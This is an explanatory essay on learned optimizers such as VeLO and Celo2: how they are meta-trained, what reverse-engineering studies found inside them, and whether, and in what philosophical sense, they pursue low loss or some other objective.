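# Do learned optimizers pursue the objective they were selected for?

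## What is a learned optimizer, and what is in dispute about it?

A learned optimizer is a small neural network that computes the changes made to another neural network during training. It replaces the fixed, hand-designed formula that engineers normally use. An earlier training process set its parameters, favouring values that left other networks with low error. The philosophical question is whether a learned optimizer pursues low error or merely produces it because that process shaped it to do so.

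Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine what output it gives for each input. A loss function measures how wrong the outputs are. For each parameter, the gradient of the loss gives how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly. Gradient descent moves each parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, recalculates the gradient, and repeats this thousands or millions of times.

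The update rule is the function that turns gradients and other training statistics into changes to the parameters. The simplest rule multiplies the gradient by a constant called the learning rate. Adam, a widely used rule from 2014, keeps running averages of recent gradients and of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. A learned optimizer uses a small network that takes much the same inputs. According to PyLO's *Background*, the documentation of an open-source library of learned optimizers, the network receives the gradient, several running averages, the parameter's current value and some signals of how long training has lasted. It outputs two numbers, which give the direction and size of the change.

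Inner training is one run in which the update rule trains a network on a task, and that network's loss is the inner loss. Meta-training is the outer process that adjusts the update rule's own parameters. It repeatedly picks a task, such as training a small image classifier, uses the rule to train a network for some number of steps, scores the result, and adjusts the rule's parameters to improve the score. This score is the meta-objective. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) describes it as defining what it means for an optimizer to be "good at optimizing". It may be the inner loss at the end of the run, the average inner loss over the run, or the loss on data held back from training. After meta-training, engineers can use the finished rule on new tasks without training it further.

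### An update rule with one number

Metz and colleagues write ordinary gradient descent as an update rule with a single adjustable number, the learning rate, which is enough to illustrate the whole arrangement.

Let the network consist of one parameter, x, which starts at 1. Let the inner loss be hx²/2, where h says how steep the task is. The gradient is then hx, and the rule subtracts α times the gradient. After one step x equals 1 − αh, and the loss is h(1 − αh)²/2. Meta-training has two tasks, one with h = 1 and one with h = 4, and the meta-objective is the sum of the two losses after that single step:

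(1 − α)²/2 + 2(1 − 4α)²

The ideal α, which takes x straight to zero, is 1 for the shallow task and 1/4 for the steep one, so no single value is ideal for both. The derivative of the sum is 65α − 17, which is zero at the best compromise, α = 17/65, or about 0.26. This is close to 1/4 because errors on the steep task increase the sum much more.

| α | Loss on h = 1 | Loss on h = 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
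| 0.15 | 0.361 | 0.320 | 0.681 |
| 0.20 | 0.320 | 0.080 | 0.400 |
| 0.25 | 0.281 | 0.000 | 0.281 |
| 17/65 | 0.273 | 0.004 | 0.277 |
| 1.00 | 0.000 | 18.000 | 18.000 |

School calculus finds the answer when the update rule has one parameter and the inner run has one step. Real update rules have thousands of parameters or more, and real inner runs have hundreds or thousands of steps. It is possible in principle to differentiate through the entire run, but Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* that the gradients tend to explode or vanish over long runs. Many researchers therefore use Evolution Strategies, which estimates the gradient by randomly perturbing the parameters and comparing the scores.

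Suppose α is 0.2 and the random perturbation is 0.05. Meta-training tries the perturbation in both directions, and the summed loss is 0.681 at α = 0.15 and 0.281 at α = 0.25. The larger value did better, so α should rise. The version of the formula that Huang and colleagues give estimates the slope by multiplying the perturbation by the difference between the two losses, then dividing by twice the variance of the perturbations. If their standard deviation is also 0.05, the estimate is 0.05 × (0.281 − 0.681) / (2 × 0.0025) = −4. The true slope at 0.2 is also −4, though the match is exact only because this meta-objective is a parabola. A step of one hundredth of that size raises α to 0.24 and lowers the summed loss from 0.40 to 0.29, and further steps bring α closer to 17/65.

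With thousands of parameters, a single pair of trials carries little information, so in practice meta-training averages over many random pairs. The course of a training run can also depend very sharply on the exact values in the update rule, and averaging over many nearby values smooths this out. Metz and colleagues report that meta-training is often extremely unstable without such smoothing.

The learned rule only multiplies a gradient by 0.26, so it is unclear in what sense it could be said to want low loss. Outcomes were compared only during meta-training, and even the information about which way is downhill comes from the gradient, which other code calculates. If somebody had typed in the same number on a whim, the rule would be the same and would behave identically on every task. But meta-training produced 0.26 rather than 0.15 because 0.26 leaves less loss behind, and no such explanation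 holds for a number typed on a whim. Much of the disagreement about learned optimizers concerns how much that explanation shows about whether they pursue low loss.

### From synaptic rules to Celo2

The idea is older than deep learning. Around 1990, Bengio and colleagues proposed in *Learning a synaptic learning rule* that the rule for changing connections between neurons could be treated as a function with adjustable parameters, shared across many neurons, and that those parameters could be found by gradient descent or genetic algorithms. They did this partly in the hope of finding plausible rules that brains might use. The modern line of work begins with *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016), which replaced the hand-written rule with a small recurrent network that carries a memory from step to step. The same recurrent network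 was applied separately to every parameter of the network being trained. On the kinds of task used in meta-training, such as training a small classifier of handwritten digits, it beat Adam and three other standard rules, each with a tuned learning rate.

In 2022, Metz and colleagues attempted the same thing at scale with VeLO, spending about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's own AI chip) on meta-training over a very wide range of tasks. On a benchmark of 83 fairly small tasks, VeLO always trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate, and it was more than four times faster on about half of them. But it did not carry over to large models. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) put its limit at about 600 million parameters and estimated that its meta-training took roughly ten times the computation that went into the language model GPT-3. Their own rule, Celo2, needed 4.5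 GPU-hours of meta-training on tiny image tasks and remained stable on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. One tradeoff is that, unlike VeLO, Celo2 learns only the update rule, so the user still has to choose the overall step size.

Few people use learned optimizers for practical work. Moudgil and colleagues attribute this "limited practical adoption" to the amount of computation meta-training takes and to poor performance on tasks unlike those used in it. Huang and colleagues, writing in July 2026, call hand-designed optimizers such as Adam and the newer Muon "the dominant choice in practice". Celo2, meta-trained with their improved method, beat well-tuned versions of both on language models with 30 and 124 million parameters, but Muon did better at 1.3 billion. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, October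 2026) presents a design with roughly 37,000 parameters that took less than one GPU-hour to meta-train, which is less than Celo2 needed. On a very small GPT-style model, it lowered the validation loss by 0.4% compared with Adam at its default settings. When it updated all of that model's parameters, each step took 2.3 times as long as with Adam. For now, then, the question of what learned optimizers pursue concerns research objects. That has an advantage, because their makers know and publish exactly what meta-training selected for, which nobody can do for an animal.

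### Two positions

One side holds that being learned does not make an optimizer any more of an agent. On this view, the objective belongs to the selection process, not to the system it produces. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that "we selected systems for X" does not imply that the resulting system optimizes X. Evolution selected animals for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that optimize for it. Turner adds that selecting for a score selects equally for whatever goes along with that score in training. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, the same process selects for reaching red objects. Likewise, in the one-number rule, selecting α for low summed loss on those two tasks is the same as selecting it for closeness to 17/65, and nothing in the number identifies low loss as its purpose.

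A companion piece, Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, makes the same point with an analogy. It compares reinforcement learning, the method that trains a system by numerical reward, to telling a hundred dogs to sit, breeding from those that do and killing the rest. This eventually produces a dog that sits on command, although no dog ever got a biscuit. People instead imagine reinforcement learning as giving a dog biscuits for sitting. Ringer's analogy fits Evolution Strategies well, because the outer process received the scores 0.681 and 0.281 and used them to move α, while neither trial value received anything.

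Both essays are about reinforcement learning, although Turner says that a similar lesson holds for loss signals. The dog analogy needs care here because some learned optimizers, such as VeLO, do receive the *inner* loss as an input while they work. They do not receive the score that meta-training gives them. Turner acknowledges that the argument shows only that selection alone does not establish a goal, and leaves open whether a particular selected system has one. Humans, for example, are products of selection and plainly have goals, though fitness is seldom among them.

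The other side holds that the right kind of history is enough for a system to have a goal. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that learning and selection can give a system something it is supposed to do and may fail to do. In reinforcement learning, a system's outputs also change its later inputs, and the training responds to that. The system ends up producing some outputs because of what they make possible later, which for Butlin is what having a goal amounts to. An image classifier has no goal in this sense, because its labels don't affect which picture comes next. On this view, present behaviour cannot settle whether a system has a goal, since a second system trained merely to copy the first one's responses would behave the same and would not be an agent. Butlin does not discuss learned optimizers, but the argument clearly bears on them, because each update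 they make changes the network from which the next gradient comes.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish a system's purpose, the job that training or design shaped it for, from its goal, what the system itself is working to bring about, if anything. They propose a third criterion, under which a system is an optimizer only if it searches internally through options for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but runs no search, so it is not an optimizer, although its designer was optimizing. This criterion depends on a system's present structure, whereas Butlin's depends on its past, so the same machine can meet one and fail the other.

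In machine learning, "optimizer" ordinarily means an update rule, whatever is inside it, so a learned optimizer is an optimizer by definition. Hubinger and colleagues use the word for a system that runs a search, which a learned optimizer may not do. They mention the kind of system that Andrychowicz and colleagues built but set it aside because optimization is its assigned task. They are worried about mesa-optimizers, their term for systems that come to run a search although nobody assigned them that task.

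### Function, goal and agency

"Does it pursue low loss?" runs together three questions that have different answers.

The easiest question is whether the update rule has a *function*. The function of a heart is to pump blood, because natural selection kept hearts for doing that. By the same reasoning, 0.26 has the function of lowering the loss on those two tasks, but the number typed on a whim does not. The sceptics have little reason to object, since Hubinger and colleagues themselves say that all AI systems have a purpose in this sense.

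The two sides disagree about whether a learned optimizer has a *goal*, partly because they mean different things by the word. Turner would look at choices and say that a system optimizes for reward if it reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. Hubinger and colleagues would look for a represented objective and a search. Butlin looks at the learning history, and says that having a goal in this sense is not the same as a person having an aim in mind. Someone could consistently accept that a learned optimizer has a goal in Butlin's sense and deny that it has one in the other two.

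Most accounts treat whether a system is an *agent* as a separate question from whether it has a goal, but Butlin holds that all agents and only agents have goals. A planning program that works from a model supplied by its programmer is an optimizer for Hubinger and colleagues, since it searches through plans, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, because it has learned nothing. The heart is not an agent either, since it has a function but no goal. The one-number rule is not an agent on his account either, because its run ends after a single step, before its change to x can affect any later gradient, and not because of its size. VeLO's runs, by contrast, last for thousands of steps.

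## What does a learned optimizer compute at each step?

At each step, VeLO runs two networks of very different size. A fairly large one runs once for every weight tensor, an array of parameters such as all the weights between two layers, and a tiny one runs once for every parameter. A model with a hundred million parameters may have only a few hundred tensors, so VeLO saves computation by running only the tiny network for each parameter. Even so, Metz and colleagues measured VeLO's computation per parameter at 46 times that of plain gradient descent.

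### One step of VeLO

At each step, the optimizer first updates a set of running averages using fixed formulas that involve no learning. These averages track each parameter's gradient over three timescales, the square of that gradient over one, and the inner loss over ten. Adam keeps similar averages of the gradient, but not of the loss.

The larger network, an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) with 512 units, runs next. Every tensor gets its own copy, with the same weights but a separate memory. For certain signals, the code feeds every copy the largest value across all the tensors, so the copies share some information. Each copy also receives summary statistics of its tensor's gradients, the recent trend of the loss, and the fraction of training completed.

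Metz and colleagues built the loss signals so that the scale of the loss cancels out. A value near −1 means that the loss is falling over a given window, 0 means that it is flat, and 1 means that it is diverging. These inputs can show that training has stalled, but not whether the loss is stuck at 3 or at 0.3.

VeLO tracks progress by the fraction of training completed, so the user has to state in advance how many steps the run will last. This is VeLO's only setting. At step t of T, the code computes tanh(10(t/T − s)) for nine values of s between 0.03 and 1.1. Each result switches from about −1 to about 1 as the run passes the fraction s. Halfway through a run of any length, the result is 0.76 for s = 0.4 and −0.76 for s = 0.6.

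For each tensor, the LSTM outputs one number that scales the step for the whole tensor and a list of mixing weights. VeLO uses the mixing weights to combine a bank of tiny networks into a weighted sum. The bank holds 256 networks, according to *Celo* (Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025), the paper on Celo2's predecessor. The sum is a new tiny network with two hidden layers of four units each. The code does not score the 256 networks against each other or select one. The LSTM therefore changes parameters only indirectly, in effect by producing a new update rule for each tensor at every step.

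The new tiny network takes one parameter's value, gradient and running averages, and outputs a direction d and a magnitude m. The code computes 0.001 · d · exp(0.001 · m), then multiplies the result by the LSTM's step-size factor and by the norm of the tensor, which measures the overall size of its parameters. If d is 2, m is 700, the step-size factor is 1 and the norm is 5, the code subtracts 0.001 × 2 × 2.01 × 5, or about 0.02, from the parameter. Raising m by 700 more would roughly double the change. The next batch of data then gives a new gradient and loss, and the cycle repeats.

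Metz and colleagues tested how VeLO responds to the stated length of training by running it on the same task for 1,000 to 10,000 steps. Each time, the loss dropped sharply just before the stated end. The size of VeLO's updates rose quickly at the start and then gradually declined. VeLO learned this kind of schedule, which engineers often program by hand.

### How VeLO got its weights

All of VeLO's weights come from about four weeks of meta-training on up to 4,000 TPU chips. Metz and colleagues generated the tasks automatically, varying the type and size of the network, the dataset and the loss function. They also altered some tasks, for example by delaying the gradients for a few steps or lowering the numerical precision. Some tasks consisted of training another learned optimizer.

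As in the one-number example, Evolution Strategies tried each random perturbation of VeLO's weights in both directions. The two resulting versions of VeLO trained the same network from the same starting parameters on the same batches of data, so any difference in the result came from the perturbation. The comparison used only the inner loss at the end of the run, so earlier steps affected meta-training only through their effect on that final loss.

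This required complete inner training runs, of 200 to 20,000 steps at first and up to 200,000 later. Scoring short segments would have taken much less compute, but a rule that does well over fifty steps may do badly over fifty thousand. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2018) had already reported that ordinary backpropagation through short segments gives strongly biased gradients.

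The meta-training procedure complicates the statement that VeLO was selected for low final loss. Losses on different tasks have very different scales, so Metz and colleagues rescaled each task's gradient estimate to length one before averaging. A task on which a perturbation changes the final loss by 2 then counts no more than a task on which it changes the loss by 0.002. They acknowledge that this gives up "a well-defined meta-objective", so there is no single score that the whole process was lowering.

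The team also changed VeLO's training while it ran, based on results from a set of evaluation tasks. They added larger tasks when VeLO began to overfit the smallest ones. When some evaluation runs diverged, they returned to an earlier checkpoint and doubled the batch size. When long runs went badly, they raised the maximum length from 20,000 steps to 200,000. They call the procedure "relatively ad-hoc and not easily replicated". VeLO's weights therefore reflect the engineers' judgement about what makes a good optimizer as well as the final losses.

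### Celo2 leaves the step size to the user

In Celo2, Moudgil and colleagues kept only a small network with two hidden layers of eight units. It takes a parameter's value, its gradient and several running averages as input, and outputs a single number for the direction of the change. Celo2 has no LSTM and receives no loss signals or measure of training time.

They also normalised the output by dividing all the outputs for a tensor by their root mean square. If the network outputs 3 and −4 for a tensor with two parameters, the root mean square is √((9 + 16)/2), or 3.54, so the normalised outputs are 0.85 and −1.13. Outputs of 0.03 and −0.04 would give the same result. The network therefore determines only the direction of each change and its size relative to the others in the tensor. For weight matrices, the code first applies a step borrowed from Muon that stops a few directions from dominating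 the update.

The user sets the overall step size and decides how it should rise and fall during training. In most of their tests, Moudgil and colleagues tried seven step sizes and kept the one that gave the best final result. The user, not Celo2, carries out this search.

Meta-training used four image-classification tasks, with images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels and runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. The meta-objective was the average loss over the run, not the final loss. Moudgil and colleagues adjusted the rule every 50 steps using Persistent Evolution Strategies, which avoids the bias that comes from using short segments of a run by keeping track of all the perturbations the run has received so far. Hand-designed parts of the method also lowered the loss. On a language model with 30 million parameters, the validation loss was 3.81 with normalised outputs and 3.96 without them. It was 4.42 when they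 left out the random rescaling of tasks during meta-training.

### Four small learned optimizers taken apart

These descriptions cover the optimizers' architecture but not what the trained weights compute. The most detailed answer dates from 2020 and concerns much smaller systems. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues meta-trained one learned optimizer for each of four tasks and then analysed its internal states. Each optimizer was a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, with a separate copy for every parameter. Each copy received only its parameter's gradient, and was not given the loss, the step number or any information from the other copies. The meta-objective was the average loss over inner runs of 200 steps, and meta-training took a few hours on one TPU core.

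The first task was linear regression, whose loss surface is a simple bowl. The second was minimizing the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem with two parameters and a curved, narrow valley. The other two were training a network of 8,577 parameters to separate two interlocking crescents of points ("two moons") and training one of 82,250 parameters to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. On all four, the learned optimizer had a lower average loss than momentum, RMSProp and Adam, even though each of those used the best of 2,500 settings.

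Maheswaranathan and colleagues plotted the parameter change against the gradient while holding the network's memory constant. For plain gradient descent, this plot is a straight line whose slope is the learning rate, so the slope for a learned optimizer can serve as its effective learning rate. They also looked for fixed points, which are memory states that stay the same from one step to the next as long as the gradient does. Near a fixed point, a complicated network behaves almost like a linear system, which can be split into separate directions called eigenmodes. A small displacement along an eigenmode shrinks by a constant factor at every step.

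Hand-written **momentum** keeps a velocity v, which it updates to βv + g, where g is the gradient and β is a constant such as 0.9, so old gradients continue to move the parameter for a while. Near its fixed point, the learned optimizer follows almost the same formula along each eigenmode, with the shrinking factor in place of β. If the factor is 0.9, 35% of a gradient's effect remains after ten steps, compared with practically none if it is 0.2. On the first three tasks, one or two eigenmodes produced nearly all of the momentum. On MNIST, several contributed, which amounts to momentum over several timescales.

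Partway through meta-training, one learned optimizer for linear regression was essentially momentum. Its main eigenmode had the learning rate and β that are mathematically optimal for that task, and when Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran this eigenmode alone, it matched the full network almost exactly. The network beat momentum after more meta-training, but before then, momentum with two typed-in constants would have behaved almost identically, so the puzzle about the typed-in 0.26 arises for this network too.

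The plots also showed **gradient clipping**, a standard technique for limiting the effect of very large gradients. Beyond a certain size, a larger gradient no longer produced a larger change. The effect was strong on the Rosenbrock function, where a step out of the valley meets a very steep slope, and almost absent on linear regression. On MNIST, very large gradients produced smaller changes than moderate ones. Maheswaranathan and colleagues could not explain what purpose this serves, if any.

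**Learning-rate adaptation** was the most novel mechanism. When the gradient was held at a constant nonzero value, the optimizer's memory settled into a state that depended on that value. Across many values, these states lay along an S-shaped curve, with the largest positive gradients at one end and the largest negative ones at the other. The effective learning rate fell towards either end. If a parameter's gradient stays large for many steps, its memory drifts towards one end and each further gradient has less effect. Once the gradients shrink, the memory returns to the middle and the learning rate recovers. Adam achieves a similar effect through a different mechanism, dividing by a running estimate of gradient size.

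The MNIST optimizer's memory could instead settle anywhere along a line of states, even when the gradient was zero, and the learning rate varied along that line. Biases had lower learning rates than weights, and later layers had higher ones than earlier layers. The network had no input that identified the layer, so it may have responded to typical differences in gradient size. Maheswaranathan and colleagues stress that this finding is only a correlation.

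### Schedules that run without any gradient

On two tasks, linear regression and MNIST, the effective learning rate also followed a schedule, rising at first and then falling. Surprisingly, it did so when Maheswaranathan and colleagues fed the network a gradient of zero at every step, which gave it no information about the task.

The learning rate changes during a run because it depends on where the optimizer's memory is. The memory starts away from its fixed point and moves there by itself. This movement does not change the parameter, because it is in directions that do not affect the network's output.

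A toy version needs only one extra number, q, which starts at 1 and shrinks by 2% at every step, whatever the gradient is. Each step changes the parameter by −(0.01 + 0.1q) times the gradient, so the learning rate is 0.11 at the start, 0.046 after 50 steps and 0.012 after 200. If the gradient is always zero, the parameter never changes, but q still falls, so the optimizer would respond less to a gradient the later it arrived. Subtracting a second number that fades faster would also produce the initial rise.

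These optimizers still use gradients. In a real run, gradients also change the memory, and every mechanism described above responds to them. But part of the timing needs no information about how training is going. Meta-training could build such a timer because every run started from the same memory state and lasted 200 steps, so the distance travelled along the path reliably indicated how much of the run was left. The timer would contribute the same slowdown late in training even if training had made no progress, so smaller steps don't necessarily mean that the optimizer is getting close to a minimum.

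Celo's step-size schedule, by contrast, does depend on the loss. Celo consists of an update rule and an LSTM that sets the overall step size. Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained the rule first and then the LSTM, in 24 GPU-hours altogether. The LSTM receives only the trend of the loss and the fraction of training completed. They found that its schedules varied with both the task and the length of the run. Runs of the same length have the same fraction completed at each step, so the differences between tasks must come from the loss. On 17 test tasks, the update rule alone roughly matched the final loss of well-tuned Adam, with a typical score of 0.99 on a scale where 1 is a tie and higher is better. Adding the LSTM raised the score to 1.20.

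### Memory, feedback and a clock

| | Optimizers analysed in 2020 | VeLO | Celo2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives | One parameter's gradient | Gradients, parameter values, trend of the loss | Gradients, parameter values |
| Memory | GRU state for each parameter | Running averages, LSTM state for each tensor | Running averages |
| Clock | Sometimes an internal timer | Fraction of the run completed | None |
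| Who sets the overall step size | The network | The network | The user |
| Meta-training | A few hours on one TPU core | About 4,000 TPU-months | 4.5 GPU-hours |

None of these studies reports a learned optimizer that compares candidate updates before making one, predicts future loss, or stores a target value for the loss. Hubinger and colleagues would look for the first of these before calling something an optimizer in their sense. The networks analysed in 2020 probably lack all three. They never receive the loss, so they have nothing to compare with a target, and each copy receives the gradient of only one parameter, which is very little information for predicting how a whole network will perform.

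VeLO's design also limits what it can compute within a step. The code supplies the loss only at the current parameters, so VeLO cannot measure the loss an update would produce before committing to it. If VeLO compares options at all, it must do so within a single pass through the LSTM, or by applying an update and responding to the loss on later steps.

The closest thing to a hint of foresight comes from *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (Sobotka, Šimánek and Vašata, 2023). They studied the paths that training takes under small LSTM optimizers, but did not examine the optimizers' memory states. Many networks have symmetries. In some, for example, doubling the weights and bias going into a neuron and halving the weights coming out does not change the output. The loss also stays the same, so the gradient has no component in that direction. The learned optimizers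 nevertheless moved a long way in such directions, mostly at the start of training, when the loss was falling fastest. When Sobotka and colleagues penalised this movement during meta-training, the resulting optimizers were much slower.

They suggest that the optimizer may be moving to a better starting point for its next step, a move that would pay off only later. They leave this idea for future study, and their own results are a reason for caution, because Lion, a short formula found by an automated search over programs, also breaks these symmetries while using little more than the sign of an averaged gradient. A fixed rule that meta-training rewarded would produce the same movement without any prediction.

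Learned optimizers might still perform a search or a prediction that nobody has reported. The methods used in 2020 are good at detecting mechanisms that resemble known optimization techniques, and they work best near fixed points, where a network is almost linear. A comparison between options could take place elsewhere in the network and leave no obvious trace in the plots these methods produce. Maheswaranathan and colleagues say they lack a "holistic picture" of how the mechanisms fit together. Later work has mostly turned to other questions. *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization* (Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2022), for example, uses similar mathematics to find out when training with a learned optimizer remains stable.

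The gap matters most for VeLO. Metz and colleagues call understanding what it does "currently difficult" and list reverse-engineering it as an open question. Its LSTM has about two million weights and receives the trend of the loss, the time left in the run and signals from every other tensor. The simplicity of a small network that receives one gradient at a time is therefore weak evidence about what a system like VeLO has learned to compute.

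## If it pursues an objective, which one?

Suppose that a learned optimizer does pursue something. Calling it "low loss" leaves open which loss, on what data and at what point in training. There are at least seven candidates:

- a step downhill now, whatever happens later
- low inner loss on the current task, with no deadline
- low inner loss at the end of the run
- low average inner loss over the run
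- low validation loss, on data held back from training
- good scores across all the tasks used in meta-training
- survival of the rule's own parameters in meta-training

In an ordinary run, the same updates serve nearly all of these candidate objectives, so a falling loss is little help in telling them apart. Cases where the objectives require different updates are more useful.

### Three runs ranked by different objectives

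Let three update rules train the same network for three steps, starting from a loss of 1.0.

| Run | Loss after each step | Average loss | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.20 |
| B | 1.2, 0.9, 0.05 | 0.717 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.7, 0.15, 0.12 | 0.323 | 0.12 |

Between A and B, selection on average loss favours A, while selection on final loss favours B, even though B's first step increased the loss. Minimising average loss is also different from reducing the loss as much as possible on the first step. A has the lowest loss after one step, but C has a slightly lower average because its second step reduces the loss so much.

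Ranking the runs by validation loss could change the order again. If B's network reached 0.05 by memorising its training examples, its loss on new examples might be 0.6, while A's might be 0.3. We can't rank the runs by the candidate with no deadline, because three steps don't show where each run would end up if it continued.

### Final loss against average loss

Designers often meta-train an optimizer on a different objective from the one they say they want. Andrychowicz and colleagues defined a good optimizer by the loss at the end of the run. But they computed meta-gradients by backpropagation, and if only the last step counted, the earlier parts of a run would provide no training signal. They therefore used the sum of the losses at every step, which, they note, "changes the objective function". They also ignored the effect of each update on later gradients, to avoid computing second derivatives.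 Finally, they kept the optimizer with the best final validation loss. So at least three objectives shaped this system, and it is unclear which of them the finished optimizer would be pursuing.

VeLO's history is simpler, since its meta-training used the training loss at the end of complete runs. Metz and colleagues chose this partly because it produced lower losses than using the average loss did. They report that VeLO's loss may plateau during a run or, in extreme cases, rise for a while. It also drops sharply just before the end of the run, whatever run length the user specifies. This drop is better evidence than the rise, which can be a mistake, and it fits the objective of a low final loss much better than the objective of reducing the loss at each step.

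The candidate objective with no deadline also fits the evidence poorly. When Metz and colleagues let VeLO run past its stated end, the loss tended to drift slowly upwards. In a comparison on 620 tasks, continuing this way was the worst of four ways to extend a run in 52% of cases. However, meta-training never included steps beyond the stated end, so the poor results may only reflect a lack of training on them.

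The optimizers that Maheswaranathan and colleagues studied show the opposite pattern. Meta-training selected them for low average loss. On linear regression, their loss fell quickly at first, but momentum overtook them late in the run. Maheswaranathan and colleagues explain that the average depends mostly on the early steps, when losses are large. In a run of 200 steps, lowering the loss by 10 for a single early step improves the average by 0.05, while lowering it from 0.01 to 0.001 for the whole second half improves the average by only 0.0045.

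Both cases suggest that the meta-objective affects behaviour in recognisable ways, but inferring the meta-objective from behaviour is unreliable. Moudgil and colleagues selected Celo2 for average loss over runs of at most 2,000 steps. When they used it to train an image classifier for 50,000 steps, it reached VeLO's final loss in about half as many steps as VeLO. Someone who saw only the final losses would probably guess that Celo2, not VeLO, was the one selected for final loss.

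### Short-horizon bias

The choice between early and late progress matters most when gradients are noisy. Suppose that a network has two parameters. One starts at 1 and has a curvature (the h of the one-number example) of 1, and its gradient contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The other starts at 10 and has a curvature of only 0.01 and no noise. Each contributes 0.5 to the initial loss. The table gives the average loss, over the noise, for two schedules:

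| Step | Learning rate 0.1 throughout | Learning rate 1, then 0.1 after step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 0.436 | 0.567 |
| 110 | 0.428 | 0.150 |

The large learning rate keeps the steep parameter bouncing around, but it moves the shallow one ten times as fast as the small rate does. Anyone who compared the schedules at any point in the first 100 steps would choose the small learning rate. Ten steps after the second schedule cuts its rate, most of the bouncing has died down, and the second schedule's loss is about a third of the first's.

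Wu, Ren and colleagues analysed this effect on a similar problem with 1,000 parameters in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018). A schedule tuned for the loss after 250 steps reached a loss of 4.25, compared with 42.19 for the best fixed settings and 63.86 for a greedy schedule, which minimised the loss one step ahead each time. They also tuned schedules for a small network that classifies handwritten digits. After 20,000 steps, the training loss was more than a thousand times higher with a schedule tuned for 100 steps than with one tuned for the full 20,000.

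The schedule that ended at 4.25 made little early progress in the steepest directions, then produced a large drop in loss once its learning rate began to fall. VeLO shows roughly the same pattern, but this schedule is a fixed list of numbers with no inputs. The pattern is therefore good evidence that VeLO was selected for final loss, but weak evidence that it accepts a high loss now *for the sake of* a low one later.

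Wu and colleagues also show that the bias requires both noise and uneven curvature. On a noise-free quadratic bowl, the greedy choice of learning rate and momentum gives the lowest possible loss at every step, so the same updates minimize greedy, average and final loss. The linear regression task is a noise-free bowl, so nothing in the task itself forces a choice between early and late progress. The trade-off arose because a small network, given only a single parameter's gradient, had to work on many random problems. The meta-objective determined whether the learned optimizer did better early or late.

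Meta-training in short segments can even push a rule away from the intended objective. Metz and colleagues (2018) meta-trained only Adam's learning rate, starting close to the best value. With very short segments, the learning rate moved away from that value and the loss over the full run got worse. The combined gradient from the segments generally pointed against the true gradient.

*Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) introduced the correction that Celo2 uses, which is to keep a running total of the perturbations. If a learning rate is perturbed by +0.05 in the first segment of a run and by −0.02 in the second, the network enters the second segment already affected by the first perturbation. The method therefore attributes the second segment's loss to the total, +0.03, and not to −0.02 alone.

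This removes the bias from short segments but not from short runs. Moudgil and colleagues sampled Celo2's run lengths on a logarithmic scale, so about half the runs were shorter than 450 steps. Huang and colleagues point out that starting every run from scratch also uses much of the computation on early steps that the rule already handles well. Their method saves the state in which a run reached its lowest loss and often starts a later run from that state.

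Frequent restarts of this kind made meta-training unstable, so Huang and colleagues first train the rule to imitate a standard optimizer, then gradually replace imitation with the task loss. For Celo2, imitating Muon worked best. The earliest stage of its meta-training therefore selects for resemblance to Muon, an objective that is not among the seven candidates and is not a loss on any task.

### Validation loss and a pull towards zero

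Metz and colleagues (2018) also compared learned optimizers meta-trained on training loss with others meta-trained on validation loss. Those selected on training loss lowered that loss faster but did poorly on test data. We would expect this if each optimizer pursued its own meta-objective, but later work suggests that selecting for validation loss can produce something cruder.

In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020), Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues meta-trained an optimizer on average validation loss over about 6,000 tasks. They then ran it on the loss (x − y)²/2, which is zero everywhere on the line x = y. From (3, 1), plain gradient descent with small steps goes straight to (2, 2), the nearest point on the line. Adam's paths also went to the nearest point. The learned optimizer moved towards the line but also drifted towards (0, 0), as if the loss included a penalty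 on large parameters.

Drifting along the line does not lower the loss, so "lower the loss" doesn't fully describe what this optimizer does. The drift doesn't lower validation loss either, because the task has no data. Small weights often help a network do well on new data, which is probably why meta-training produced the pull towards zero. Turner's example of the agent that learns to reach red objects is similar. If the optimizer pursues anything here, small parameters are a better candidate than low validation loss.

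### Handing the rule a different loss

The optimizers that Maheswaranathan and colleagues analysed receive only gradients. Reversing the sign of every gradient gives them the inputs they would get if the task were to minimise the *negative* of the loss. They then make the updates that suit that task, and the original loss goes up. For example, on the task with h = 1, one step of the one-number rule normally moves x from 1 to 0.74 and lowers the loss from 0.50 to 0.27. With the gradient reversed, it moves x to 1.26 and raises the loss to 0.80.

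If someone swaps the labels "cat" and "dog" in a dataset, the same learned update rule will train a network to call cats dogs. Adding 3 to a loss leaves its gradients unchanged, so a rule that takes only gradients as input cannot pursue the original loss rather than the altered one. Any goal such a rule has must therefore be something like "lower whatever loss is supplied", rather than a particular outcome such as an accurate classifier.

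False information can also misdirect a creature with a definite goal. A sailor with a reversed compass sails away from the harbour while still wanting to reach it, but he can see the coastline and realise that something is wrong. A gradient-only rule has no other information that could conflict with the gradient, so there is no reason to call it mistaken about the original loss rather than indifferent to it.

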